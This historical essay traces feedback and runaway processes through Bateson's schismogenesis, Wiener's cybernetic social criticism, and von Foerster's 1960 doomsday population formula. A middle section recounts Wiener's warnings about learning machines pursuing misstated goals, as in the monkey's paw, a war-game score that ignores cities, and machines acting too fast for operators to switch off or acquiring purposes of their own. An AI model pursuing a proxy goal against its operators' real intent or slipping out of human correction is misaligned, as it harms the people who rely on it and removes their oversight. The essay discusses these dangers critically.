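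Among the Iatmul, a man who took violence too far faced a stronger check. His wives would leave, his brothers-in-law would turn against him, and he would live in fear of sorcery. Damping that grows with the deviation in this way can stop a runaway even when the reactions driving it stay as strong as before.

Bateson also thought that people who became aware of the process might respond to it instead of continuing to play their parts, much as Richardson's nations might if they stopped to think. But he observed that believing a tragic outcome was inevitable could hasten it. He offered the whole list as suggestions from general knowledge of human behaviour, and wrote that no carefully collected material yet demonstrated such processes.

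### Bateson's algebra

Bateson turned to mathematics in *Bali: The Value System of a Steady State* (1949), reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. By then he had attended the early Macy conferences, and he described his vicious circles as "regenerative", an older word for positive feedback that he borrowed from communications engineering. He noted that the same circuit can be regenerative or self-correcting, depending on its load and timing.

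He then used Richardson's work to restate schismogenesis. In symmetrical rivalry, he wrote, the intensity of A's actions is proportional to the amount by which B is ahead of A, so the stimulus is (B − A). In an arms race, that intensity is the rate of arming. Richardson's equations for submission didn't fit complementary schismogenesis, because they described submission as slowing and eventually reversing a warlike effort. Bateson proposed his own stimulus, (A − B), in which each side acts according to how far it is ahead.

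The first formula doesn't do what he wanted. Let x and y be the two sides' levels, and let p be the speed with which both react. If each acts in proportion to how far it is behind, then

dx/dt = p(y − x)

dy/dt = p(x − y).

Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 0, so the total never changes. Subtracting them gives d(x − y)/dt = −2p(x − y), so the gap shrinks exponentially. Two sides that start at 10 and 12 both approach 11, which means the leader disarms. Bateson may have meant that the leader stops arming, since he mentioned efforts to arm only for the case where the term is positive. In that case the side that is behind climbs to 12 and the race ends. On either reading, neither side exceeds the stronger side's starting level.

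These are Richardson's equations for rivalry without the terms for cost and grievance, so Bateson had adopted the version that Richardson rejected because it cannot run away.

With the complementary term, the signs change:

dx/dt = p(x − y)

dy/dt = p(y − x).

In the formula for dominance, the total is again constant, but d(x − y)/dt = 2p(x − y), so the gap grows exponentially. This formula produces a runaway, unlike the formula for rivalry, which brings the two sides' levels together. Whichever side starts ahead, however slightly, will dominate. The weaker side's level eventually falls below zero, and Bateson welcomed the negative numbers as a mathematical counterpart of submission.

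Symmetrical rivalry escalates only if each side aims at more than equality. If each wants to be m units ahead, then dx/dt = p(y + m − x), and similarly for y, and both levels climb by about pm a year forever. This escalation doesn't accelerate, and any damping proportional to the level will eventually stop it. If each instead wants to be ahead by a fraction r of the other's level, the first equation becomes dx/dt = p((1 + r)y − x), and the total grows exponentially at the rate pr. The table compares the four cases, with p = 0.1 a year.

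| Years | Each wants to draw level | Each wants a lead of 2 units | Each wants a lead of 50 per cent | Each acts on its own lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 12 | 10 and 12 | 10 and 12 | 10 and 12 |
| 10 | 10.9 and 11.1 | 12.9 and 13.1 | 18.1 and 18.2 | 3.6 and 18.4 |
| 20 | 11.0 and 11.0 | 15.0 and 15.0 | 29.9 and 29.9 | −43.6 and 65.6 |

In Richardson's notation, if each side wants a 50 per cent lead, the reaction k is 1.5p and the damping a is p, so reaction outweighs damping and the pair is unstable. The same equation describes two sides that want only equality but overestimate each other by half, which boasting seems quite likely to cause.

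Bateson's verbal account of rivalry is better than his formula because it doesn't include the mistaken subtraction. He had written that more boasting on one side provokes more on the other, with no condition about who is ahead. This reaction depends on the rival's level, as Richardson's term ky does, and it can run away if it is strong enough.

### Can one kind of schismogenesis cancel the other?

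Bateson liked that his two stimulus terms had opposite signs, because this seemed to explain his observation that a little symmetrical rivalry tends to relieve the strain of an overly complementary relationship.

The equations support Bateson up to a point. If rivalry of strength p and dominance of strength s act together, the gap changes at the rate 2(s − p), so the squire's cricket lowers the rate by adding rivalry. But a small amount of cricket reduces it only slightly, and stops the runaway only if the relationship was already close to the threshold. The equations don't produce the disproportionate effect that Bateson expected. That would have to come from something else, such as the villagers seeing the squire differently after bowling him out.

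The reverse remedy, adding complementary terms to a race, does worse. If each side wants a 50 per cent lead and the complementary terms are of equal strength, the total still grows by 5 per cent a year, because the terms take from one side whatever they add to the other. Yet in a later passage, reproduced on the page *bateson quotes*, Bateson claimed that an arms race slows when the nations accept complementary themes such as dominance or dependency. He may well be right, but perhaps for a different reason. A country that accepts a junior role stops matching its rival's weapons, so its reaction constant falls.

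In the 1949 essay, Bateson also changed his view of how escalation proceeds. Richardson's equations, as Bateson read them, implied exponential growth limited only by something like fatigue. Bateson now thought that human contests tend to rise to a climax and then release their tension, as in orgasm. He suspected that the wish for this release draws people into struggles that common sense would tell them to avoid, and that it plays a part in war, although very few soldiers in a modern war experience anything of the kind. He offered no measurements for this idea either. On this account, the participants may want the escalation for its own sake, a motive that Richardson's equations leave out.

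### Bali as the counter-case

After finishing *Naven*, Bateson worked with Margaret Mead in Bali. He reported finding no schismogenic sequences there, apart from some exceptions, which he described in detail. This mattered to his theory because he had assumed that people have a general tendency to drive each other on. If a whole society could avoid it, the tendency might depend on upbringing and custom.

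The main exception occurred between parents and small children. A mother would flirt with her child and excite it, but as the child approached a climax and threw its arms around her neck, her attention would wander. If the child then worked itself up towards a tantrum, she would watch with amusement or brush off its attacks without anger. Bateson thought that such experiences could teach the child to distrust this sort of involvement. He saw a similar absence of climax in Balinese music, whose intensity followed the development of a formal pattern. Storytellers also paused after a sentence or two and waited for a listener to ask about some detail, and these interruptions seemed to break the tension.

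Adults had a formal way to handle quarrels. Two men would register their quarrel at the office of the Rajah's local representative and agree that whichever of them spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. They could cancel the contract if they later made up. Bateson interpreted the procedure as fixing their hostility at its existing level rather than reconciling them. In the feedback loop, the agreement cut the channel through which one man's words could provoke the other's.

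Rank left little room for rivalry, because nobody could compete for a higher position in either the caste system or the village council. A man could lose his membership of the hierarchy for some offences, but if the others took him back, he returned to his old place. The village did escalate its response to defiance. A fine began very small, rose steeply if the offender delayed, and became enormous if he seemed to be refusing to pay. He also lost his membership until he gave up his opposition, after which the village might excuse part of the fine. The dispute escalated, but the village was so much stronger than the offender that it soon ended.

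Bateson compared Balinese society to a tightrope walker, who keeps his balance by constantly moving. The Balinese were always busy with ceremonies and art, but this activity didn't build up in one direction.

Bateson acknowledged that his data weren't precise enough to show how the children learned to avoid climaxes. He thought that anthropology could at best raise the question, and that laboratory experiments would have to answer it. He pointed to a preoccupation with balance in a large collection of Balinese carvings, but noted that the available judgements were "subjective and Occidental". He also had indications that quarrels and trances reached a plateau instead of a peak, but could not clearly document the same for sexual relations.

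War is the most awkward part of the case. People in the late 1930s remembered the old wars between the Rajahs as involving much mutual avoidance. Villagers explained an old ditch and rampart by saying that an enemy who came to fight would find the ditch and there would be no fight. But in the early eighteenth century the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem set out to conquer the neighbouring island of Lombok. Bateson acknowledged that a very different psychology must have developed there and that nobody had investigated it. If a Balinese kingdom could turn to conquest, the upbringing and customs he described were at most a restraint that other circumstances could overcome. The memories of avoidance are also weak evidence, since he collected them long after the wars and cited no count of battles or deaths.

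### What keeps the Iatmul from breaking apart?

In the 1958 epilogue to *Naven*, Bateson returned to a question he felt he had not answered in 1936, which was why Iatmul society held together. If symmetrical and complementary schismogenesis were the only processes at work, the society would sooner or later explode. He had earlier argued that the two balanced each other, but he now called this explanation unsatisfactory because it assumed that two separate processes happened to have equal and opposite values.

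Suppose, for example, that the rivalry between two clans, S, grows by 10 per cent a year and that a round of ceremonies removes 1 unit a year. Then dS/dt = 0.1S − 1, and rivalry stays constant at S = 10. But if it starts at 11, it reaches 17.4 after twenty years, and if it starts at 9, it falls to 2.6. Even a small disturbance grows over time, so the balance would not last in practice.

Now suppose that the ceremonies respond to the rivalry and remove an extra 0.15 units a year for each unit of S above 10. The equation becomes dS/dt = 0.1(S − 10) − 0.15(S − 10), or −0.05(S − 10). Rivalry still holds steady at 10, where the ceremonies remove 1 unit a year, but if it starts at 11 it now falls to about 10.4 in twenty years. The loop that amplifies rivalry is as strong as before, but the negative feedback from the ceremonies is stronger.

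The Macy conferences taught Bateson to look for links that keep a process in check. For the Iatmul, he asked whether an increase in symmetrical rivalry would itself bring about more complementary behaviour, which could restrain the rivalry. He explained the alternative, runaway, with Watt's steam engine. If the governor is built backwards, so that faster spinning lets in more steam, the engine speeds up until the steam supply reaches its limit or the flywheel breaks.

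He found his answer in naven, the ceremony that gave the book its title, in which a man dresses as a woman and clowns in front of his sister's child. The Iatmul usually held it to honour the child's achievements, such as a first killing. But an uncle would also perform it when a nephew boasted in front of him and so claimed to be his equal. The uncle responded with a caricature of submission instead of a boast of his own, which broke the chain of boast and counter-boast. Uncle and nephew usually belonged to different clans, so Bateson reasoned that more competition between two clans would lead to more insults between such pairs, and so to more naven, which would help repair the relationship between the clans.

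The society would also need a correction in the other direction, and Bateson gave three examples. In one village, two small boys behaved in a way that looked homosexual to their companions, who put sticks in their hands and made them fight. The Iatmul regarded such behavior as shamefully passive. During naven, some women dressed as men and swaggered, perhaps to compensate for their usual role as admirers. In initiation, fierce competition between the groups of initiators accompanied the extreme submission of the novices.

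Bateson's evidence for this elegant idea was limited. Asked when they performed naven, the Iatmul listed achievements first and mentioned boasting only as an afterthought. Bateson argued that boasting was the primary case and achievements were special examples of it, because success also brings a nephew closer to his uncle's level. He may have been right, but he was using his theory to decide which occasions counted. He had no figures to show that rivalry between clans made naven more frequent, or that naven made the villages more stable. He said that only a statistical study could demonstrate this, and that it would be extremely difficult. He was more confident that individuals repeatedly experienced the shift between rivalry and submission, and he expected them to learn it as a habit and bring it to their other dealings.

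The epilogue mentions arms races only as a comparison and identifies no corrective circuit between states. Thomassen also thinks Bateson never really answered his own question of how to keep schismogenesis under control. Custom gave an Iatmul uncle a way to answer a boast without making a bigger one, but a government has to find its own way to answer a rival's new battleships without escalating.

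## Where did Wiener see the danger, in an unstable society or in machines with goals?

In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener reported that Bateson and Mead had urged him to give much of his energy to the social and economic side of the field, because the need was so pressing. He shared their sense of urgency but turned them down. He still used the last chapter of the 1948 text, "Information, Language, and Society", to describe what he thought was wrong with society, mainly that it had so little to correct it. By 1960 he was warning about a different danger, a machine that corrects itself very well while pursuing a purpose that people have stated badly.

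### A society without a thermostat

Wiener took the idea of homeostasis from physiology and looked for it in communities, where he was surprised to find so little of it. He first criticized the belief that a free market regulates itself, which he said had become an official creed in the United States. If everyone tries to buy low and sell high, the argument goes, prices will settle down and the public will benefit. The usual explanation is a negative feedback loop, in which a shortage of shoes raises their price, the higher price attracts more shoemakers, and their extra shoes bring it back down.

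Wiener's answer was the theory of games, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. The theory assumes that each player follows the best policy available, given what he knows. With two players, this often leads to a definite line of play. With three or more, players can gain by forming coalitions, and Wiener argued that in most such games no coalition is sure to form or last.

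Suppose three traders have to divide £12 by majority vote. If A and B agree to take £6 each, C can offer B £7 and keep £5. A can then offer C £6 and keep £6, which leaves B with nothing. Two of the traders can overturn any division this way. At least one trader must get £4 or more, so the other two have at most £8 between them and can both gain by voting to share the whole £12.

Wiener thought business, politics and diplomacy were unstable. Coalitions end in betrayal, and if the players tire of fighting and agree to live in peace, the greatest reward goes to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. "There is no homeostasis whatever," he wrote, and he pointed to business cycles, the succession of dictatorship and revolution, and wars that everyone loses.

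The step from the game to the market is loose. Two voters can take everything from the third, but a miller and a baker who stop dealing with a grocer deprive him only of their own flour and bread. Wiener wrote that the evidence, "such as it is", was against the self-regulating market, but he gave no figures for prices or slumps. He also conceded that von Neumann's perfectly clever and ruthless player is an abstraction, since most people are reasonably sensible about what they see for themselves and reasonably kind about suffering in front of them.

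Wiener thought small communities had a good deal of homeostasis. In a country town, a man who habitually cheats his neighbours meets so much disapproval that he eventually has to leave. (The Iatmul man who took violence too far faced a similar check.) In a large society, the rich can escape public opinion through privacy, and criticism through libel laws and control of the press.

### Who controls the channels of correction?

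In a community too large for everyone to know each other, newspapers, radio, films, schools and churches have to carry the information that gossip carries in a village. Wiener thought these channels were failing for three reasons. Profitable media drive out less profitable ones. A small class of wealthy men owns the media, which naturally express their opinions. And because the media are a route to power, they attract people who want it. A country newspaper might still send its own reporters round the villages, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made.

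People competing for money and power therefore control the system that should do most to steady society. A thermostat would not keep a room at 20 degrees for long if the fuel seller could adjust the thermometer. Wiener concluded that large communities have much less shared information than small ones, and that the State is "stupider than most of its components".

Richardson and Bateson worried that the amplification, k, in the equation dx/dt = s + (k − a)x was too large, whereas Wiener complained mainly that the damping, a, was too small. If both are zero, a deviation neither grows on its own nor shrinks. Random shocks of about 1 unit a year then add up to a typical deviation of about 5 units after 25 years and 10 after 100. If society corrects a fifth of its deviation each year, the typical deviation stays below 1.7 units. A society that lacks negative feedback may therefore drift into trouble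 without any runaway.

The two faults can also combine, because a loop that damping has kept in check will run away if the damping disappears. Wiener's account of the media may even contain positive feedback, since money buys newspapers, newspapers bring influence, and influence brings more money. But he treated this as the loss of a regulator and didn't analyse it as amplification.

The remedies also differ. Richardson's nations could calm down, but Wiener's society needs corrective institutions that the powerful can't capture. Wiener didn't know how to create them. He compared people who expected a solution to mice planning to put a bell on the cat, and asked who would keep ruthless people from regaining power afterwards.

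### Worry as a runaway

Wiener described a true runaway in *Cybernetics*, but he placed it in the brain. In the chapter on psychopathology, he supposed that the brain holds short-term memories as signals travelling round loops of nerve cells. Such a signal normally dies out. If it spreads to more and more cells, it may leave too few for ordinary thought, and he suspected that this happens in severe anxiety. Less other activity then occupies the remaining cells, so the signal spreads to them more easily. The worry may eventually become part of permanent memory. He wrote that a "relatively trivial and accidental reversal of stability" could grow this way until it destroyed ordinary mental life.

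Wiener compared the treatments with how engineers deal with a computer stuck in an endless cycle. They clear its memory, shake it, give it an electrical shock, or disconnect the faulty part. He thought the nearest equivalents for people were sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. He disliked lobotomy, and remarked that killing patients would make them even easier to look after. He thought psychotherapy might also be necessary, to keep permanent memories from restarting the vicious circle. His account rested on an analogy with computers, and he offered no measurements of a worry spreading from cell to cell.

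The same chapter describes a kind of collapse that needs no feedback loop. If a telephone call passes through five switching stages, and each stage works 98 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of calls succeed. If each stage works only 87 per cent of the time, about half of them fail. The effect is sharper with more stages, so with fifty, a fall from 99 to 98 per cent at each stage cuts the success rate from about 61 to 36 per cent. Wiener thought the long chains of cells in the human brain might make it prone to such failures, with little warning.

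### Weapons and secrecy

Wiener (1950) presented these ideas to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954, when fear of Communist spies was intense in the United States. He compared the secrecy of both superpowers to that of Renaissance Venice, which had emigrant craftsmen murdered to protect its trade secrets. He argued that keeping a country's knowledge up to date was harder and more important than keeping it from an enemy.

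His reason was that a weapon is only as good as the weapons it will have to face. He thought rifles store fairly well, tanks poorly, and battleships and submarines not at all. A large stockpile may also tie a country to an outdated idea of war. Scientific knowledge loses its value in the same way if a government keeps it secret while everyone else's knowledge advances. During the war, an equation Wiener had helped solve came up in three military projects with different levels of secrecy. The secrecy kept the solution from passing between them, so making it available to all three took the equivalent of three separate discoveries.

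The rivalry between the superpowers somewhat resembles Richardson's reaction term, since each has to keep advancing because the other does. But Wiener's argument about secrecy is again mostly about missing correction. A government that hides information from its own scientists makes it harder for them to find its mistakes. Still, Steve Heims observed in his introduction to the 1989 edition that Wiener tended to regard positive feedback as only disruptive and destructive.

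### Why he doubted that cybernetics could help

Bateson and Mead hoped cybernetics might help treat the diseases of society. One of Wiener's two main objections was that social statistics cover periods too short to be useful, because conditions keep changing. It makes little sense to combine figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, or figures for venereal disease from before and after the first effective drug for syphilis.

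Wiener's other objection was that social scientists disturb what they study. Astronomers can't move the stars, and physicists usually deal with averages over enormous numbers of atoms. But a study of the stock market is likely to upset the market, and Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had visited would be quite the same again. He expected the social sciences to produce much less reliable information than the natural sciences, and thought they should leave a good deal to historians.

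Wiener was still just as critical in 1964, when he accused economists in *God and Golem, Inc* of building elaborate theories of supply and demand while paying little attention to how the quantities in them are measured. He wrote that the rules of the economic game change every ten years or so, and that applying precise formulas to such vague quantities was "a sham and a waste of time". He still thought it useful to compare society to a body, but wanted engineers and biologists to test the ideas of cybernetics first.

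These are good reasons for caution about Richardson's straight line through four points, and they also apply to Wiener's diagnosis. If nobody can measure social feedback reliably, nobody can show that a modern nation has almost none, so his chapter is best read as social criticism by a man who knew a lot about regulators. He didn't claim that cybernetics would solve society's problems. In 1947 he wrote that some people hoped the better understanding of society it offered would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power, and he called this "a very slight hope".

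### The people who use the machines

For some years Wiener's main worry about machines was what people would do with them. Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, the Dominican friar Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner" that would collect information on production and opinion, predict how people would behave, and make political decisions. He feared that it could lead to a world state that no individual could successfully oppose.

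Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. The real danger, he wrote, was that a small group might use it to control everyone else, or that leaders might govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had designed them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this by basing military policy on game theory.

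He also complained that Americans were proud of their "know-how" but had too little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, though it was clear within a week or two that he had no particular interest in its music.

### The checkers player that beat its maker

In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener took machines more seriously as a danger in their own right. He begins the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that someone hasn't put into it. The best evidence against this belief was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

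Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc* how such a program learns. It scores each possible move on features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. After a series of games, it changes the weight of each feature to favour positions that occurred mostly in games it won. Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights for these three features. Suppose that one move rates 2, 5 and 1 on them and another rates 4, 1 and 0. With the first set of weights, the first move scores higher, by 42 to 40. With the second set, the second move scores higher, by 43 to 37. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, but may not know what weights it will produce.

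Wiener recognised that this evidence has limits. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and after some instruction and practice he could beat the program again. The program also worked with a fixed list of features and had a perfectly clear goal. Still, it showed that a person can build a machine to pursue a goal without being able to predict how the machine will do so.

### The monkey's paw

The goal itself may also be wrong. Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father gets hold of a talisman that grants three wishes, and asks for £200. A man then comes from the factory where his son works to tell him that the machinery has killed the son, and that the company would like to offer £200 in sympathy. The parents wish their son back, and when his ghost knocks at the door they use the last wish to send it away. (Wiener had already written about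 such tales of magic in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so the idea was not new to him in 1960.)

The paw grants exactly what the father asks for. It doesn't occur to him to say that the money must not come from his son's death. Wiener thought a machine could follow instructions just as literally, and warned that if we can't interfere with it once it has started, we should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

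In a more ordinary example, a manufacturer programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. If the factory makes 500 more bottles a day than he can sell, he has about 90,000 unsold bottles after six months. This failure doesn't require positive feedback, in which each rise in production would cause a further rise. Negative feedback may keep the factory very close to its target rate, but the target is wrong, and better control would only bring production closer to it. The owner needs a different target, or a link that slows production when unsold stock builds up.

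### The war game

Wiener was most afraid of a learning machine that would decide when to start a nuclear war. Such a machine has to learn from experience, but getting enough experience of real nuclear war might kill everyone. Its designers would therefore have to train it on war games, and whatever those games counted as victory would become its goal.

Wiener wrote that a badly designed game could lead to a victory on points at the cost of national survival. Suppose, for example, that a game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and takes one away for each base lost. Under one plan, a country destroys 40 bases, loses 30 and keeps its cities. Under another, it destroys 60 bases, loses 40 and loses every city. The second plan wins by 20 points to 10 because the score leaves out cities. Human generals would presumably notice the omission, but nothing in the score would lead a machine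 trained on it to take the cities into account.

Wiener had no direct evidence that either superpower was building such a machine. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that one or both were considering it. His argument about what would happen if they built one doesn't depend on such evidence, but he did assume that the officers in charge would trust the machine's answer without checking it. He thought some of them would want to, because a machine that seems objective lets people avoid responsibility for a terrible decision.

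### Why not just turn it off?

People can switch the machine off in time only if they know that something is going wrong. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no information about the position of his legs. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine might have a working switch but not know when to use it.

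When people pursue a goal themselves, they usually check their progress and turn back if they don't like where they are heading. If a machine does its own checking and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, it can correct its errors, but nobody can correct its purpose along the way. So Wiener's second warning also involves missing negative feedback.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener recommended keeping people involved. A translation machine, for example, should have an expert translator to criticise and teach it. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought failsafe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of little value against dangers that nobody had recognised.

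This is sensible advice for translation, where the critic can take his time. It is less helpful for nuclear war, because machines may act too fast for people to intervene, as Wiener had argued. He also pointed out that nuclear war has no experts, since nobody has fought one in which both sides had the bomb.

In the 1960 article Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, and that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his Roman master. The danger here is too little obedience, which is in tension with his warning about the monkey's paw, where the danger is too much. Stating our wishes more carefully might help with the monkey's paw problem, but it would do little about a machine that had acquired purposes of its own. Wiener didn't explain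 how a machine would acquire them, so his argument about literal obedience is the stronger of the two.

Wiener thought goal-seeking machines could be dangerous. In 1943 he helped define a purposeful machine as one guided by its own error. By 1964 he was warning that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless we design it to.

Wiener was just as suspicious of fixed goals in society. In a 1961 article for a Soviet philosophy journal, he argued that every generation has to reconsider what its society is trying to keep stable, and that both Marxists and believers in free enterprise were trying to preserve ideas from an earlier industrial age. In *God and Golem, Inc* he added an older example, the command to be fruitful and multiply, which made sense when many children died young and medicine could do little about it. Better medicine had changed that, and he now considered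 overpopulation by far the most serious danger facing mankind.

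## How did runaway growth become a dated forecast of catastrophe?

Wiener gave no date for the overpopulation he feared in 1964, but Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, had already published one. In November 1960 he and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

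### More people, faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food and level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well enough to co-operate. But people can form coalitions, and the paper used game theory to imagine all of humanity as a single player with nature as its opponent. Wiener had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from game theory, that coalitions keep breaking up. The paper gave little reason to think a coalition of all humanity would hold, beyond the growth of cities and mass communication.

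If it does hold, a larger population is better at producing food and avoiding hazards, so the growth rate per person rises with the number of people, N. In the simplest version, the rate is N/K, where K is a constant, and the population grows according to

dN/dt = N²/K.

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by 1/K every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero at some date, T, so 1/N = (T − t)/K, which gives

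N = K/(T − t).

As t approaches T, N goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, the growth rate per person is constant, so every doubling takes the same time and the population is finite at every date. A hyperbolic population doubles in half the time left before T. With 60 years left, the next doubling takes 30 years, the one after that 15, then 7.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years.

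The table starts both kinds of growth at 3 billion people and 1.7 per cent a year.

| Years from start | Exponential, billions | Hyperbolic, billions | Hyperbolic growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 4.9 | 6 | 3.3% |
| 45 | 6.4 | 12 | 6.7% |
| 55 | 7.5 | 36 | 20% |
| 59 | 8.0 | 180 | 100% |
| 60 | 8.2 | infinite | infinite |

### The published fit

The authors didn't assume that the growth rate was exactly proportional to N. They let it vary as N^(1/k) and estimated k, K and T from 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The result was

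N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They had started by supposing that the growth rate depended only weakly on population, but a k of 0.99 means that doubling the population slightly more than doubles the rate.

The estimated date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so the formula could not single out a day. The fraction 0.87 happens to put the date 0.87 of the way through the year, on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The historian MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and sees a sense of stagecraft throughout the paper.

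"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also applies the formula to the past. The formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The formula could also fail for the future if some other condition of the past two thousand years stopped holding.

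A good fit doesn't show that co-operation caused the acceleration, for the same reason that Richardson's straight line didn't prove a reaction between the alliances. But some independent evidence supports a loop of this kind. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that more people produce more inventions, which then support more people. He compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, those with more land, and so presumably more people to begin with, had denser populations and better technology. This suggests that size helped, though he compared only a handful of regions.

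### A thermostat for people

Von Foerster and his colleagues recommended negative feedback, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population at a chosen level. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to control births, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. They thought choosing the level mattered less than finding a way to hold it constant. Wiener warned in the same year that a controller's purpose needs at least as much care as its mechanism.

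MacEachern points out that the paper doesn't specify whether the peoplo-stat would rely on birth control or coercion. He found a letter to von Foerster from a Canadian housewife who wanted women to be free to decide how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Some governments later chose coercion, including India, which ran a campaign of forced sterilisation in the 1970s, and China, which introduced its one-child policy. The demographer Dean Spears, in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says birth rates would probably have fallen without these policies.

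### Why did the formula work for so long?

Demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, and von Foerster defended it vigorously. One objection was that the formula makes the doubling time shrink towards zero, but a pregnancy takes nine months. The doubling time falls to nine months about a year and a half before doomsday, and doubling the population that fast would require every female on earth, including babies, to have twins. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

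Dorn correctly predicted that the formula would fail, but he misjudged how soon. The next table compares the formula's figures with the United Nations' current estimates for each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Population relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
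| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For about thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. Conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s kept coming out too low, and the hyperbolic formula did better, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). According to SciTechDaily, population fell behind the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994, but the two totals were so close by then that a small revision of the estimates could shift the crossing by a year.

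The formula's growth rate went wrong long before its population totals did. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula gave only 1.6 per cent for that year. After that the real rate declined while the formula's kept rising. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In the 1990s the population grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, while the formula gave an average of 3.1 per cent. The formula therefore looked most accurate around 1993, when its total was within about 1 per cent of the real one, even though its growth rate was by then roughly twice the real rate.

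The acceleration had come mainly from falling death rates. Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, but as Spears explains, death rates can fall only so far, and couples tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. The formula leaves out these limits on growth. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, the population could have grown by only about 3.5 per cent a year. The formula's growth rate passed that level in 1998, and from then on it required a higher birth rate than in 1960. By then, birth rates had been falling for decades. The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

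The forecast date, Friday 13 November 2026, passed without catastrophe. That day, IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) compared the forecast with the Maya calendar scare of 2012. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations figure of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, whereas the formula gives about 480 billion. The global birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut the paper recommended, but a peoplo-stat did not cause the fall. The population is still growing by 0.83 per cent a year, partly because large generations born earlier are now having children. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

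Some researchers still find the hyperbola useful. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from around 1700, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. His curve would reach infinity in 2030, but he predicts that population will peak then instead. He may be roughly right about the shape, given the rise and fall of births, but 2030 seems very early for a peak, since the world is still adding almost 70 million people a year.

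### The Limits to Growth

The other famous forecast of the period included the damping that von Foerster's equation left out. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was a report to the Club of Rome, a private group of businessmen, scientists and officials. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using methods developed by Jay Forrester. Forrester was an engineer who had designed automatic control systems during the war and later applied feedback models to firms and cities. The report's computer model, World3, calculated how population, industry, food, resources and pollution would affect each other up to 2100.

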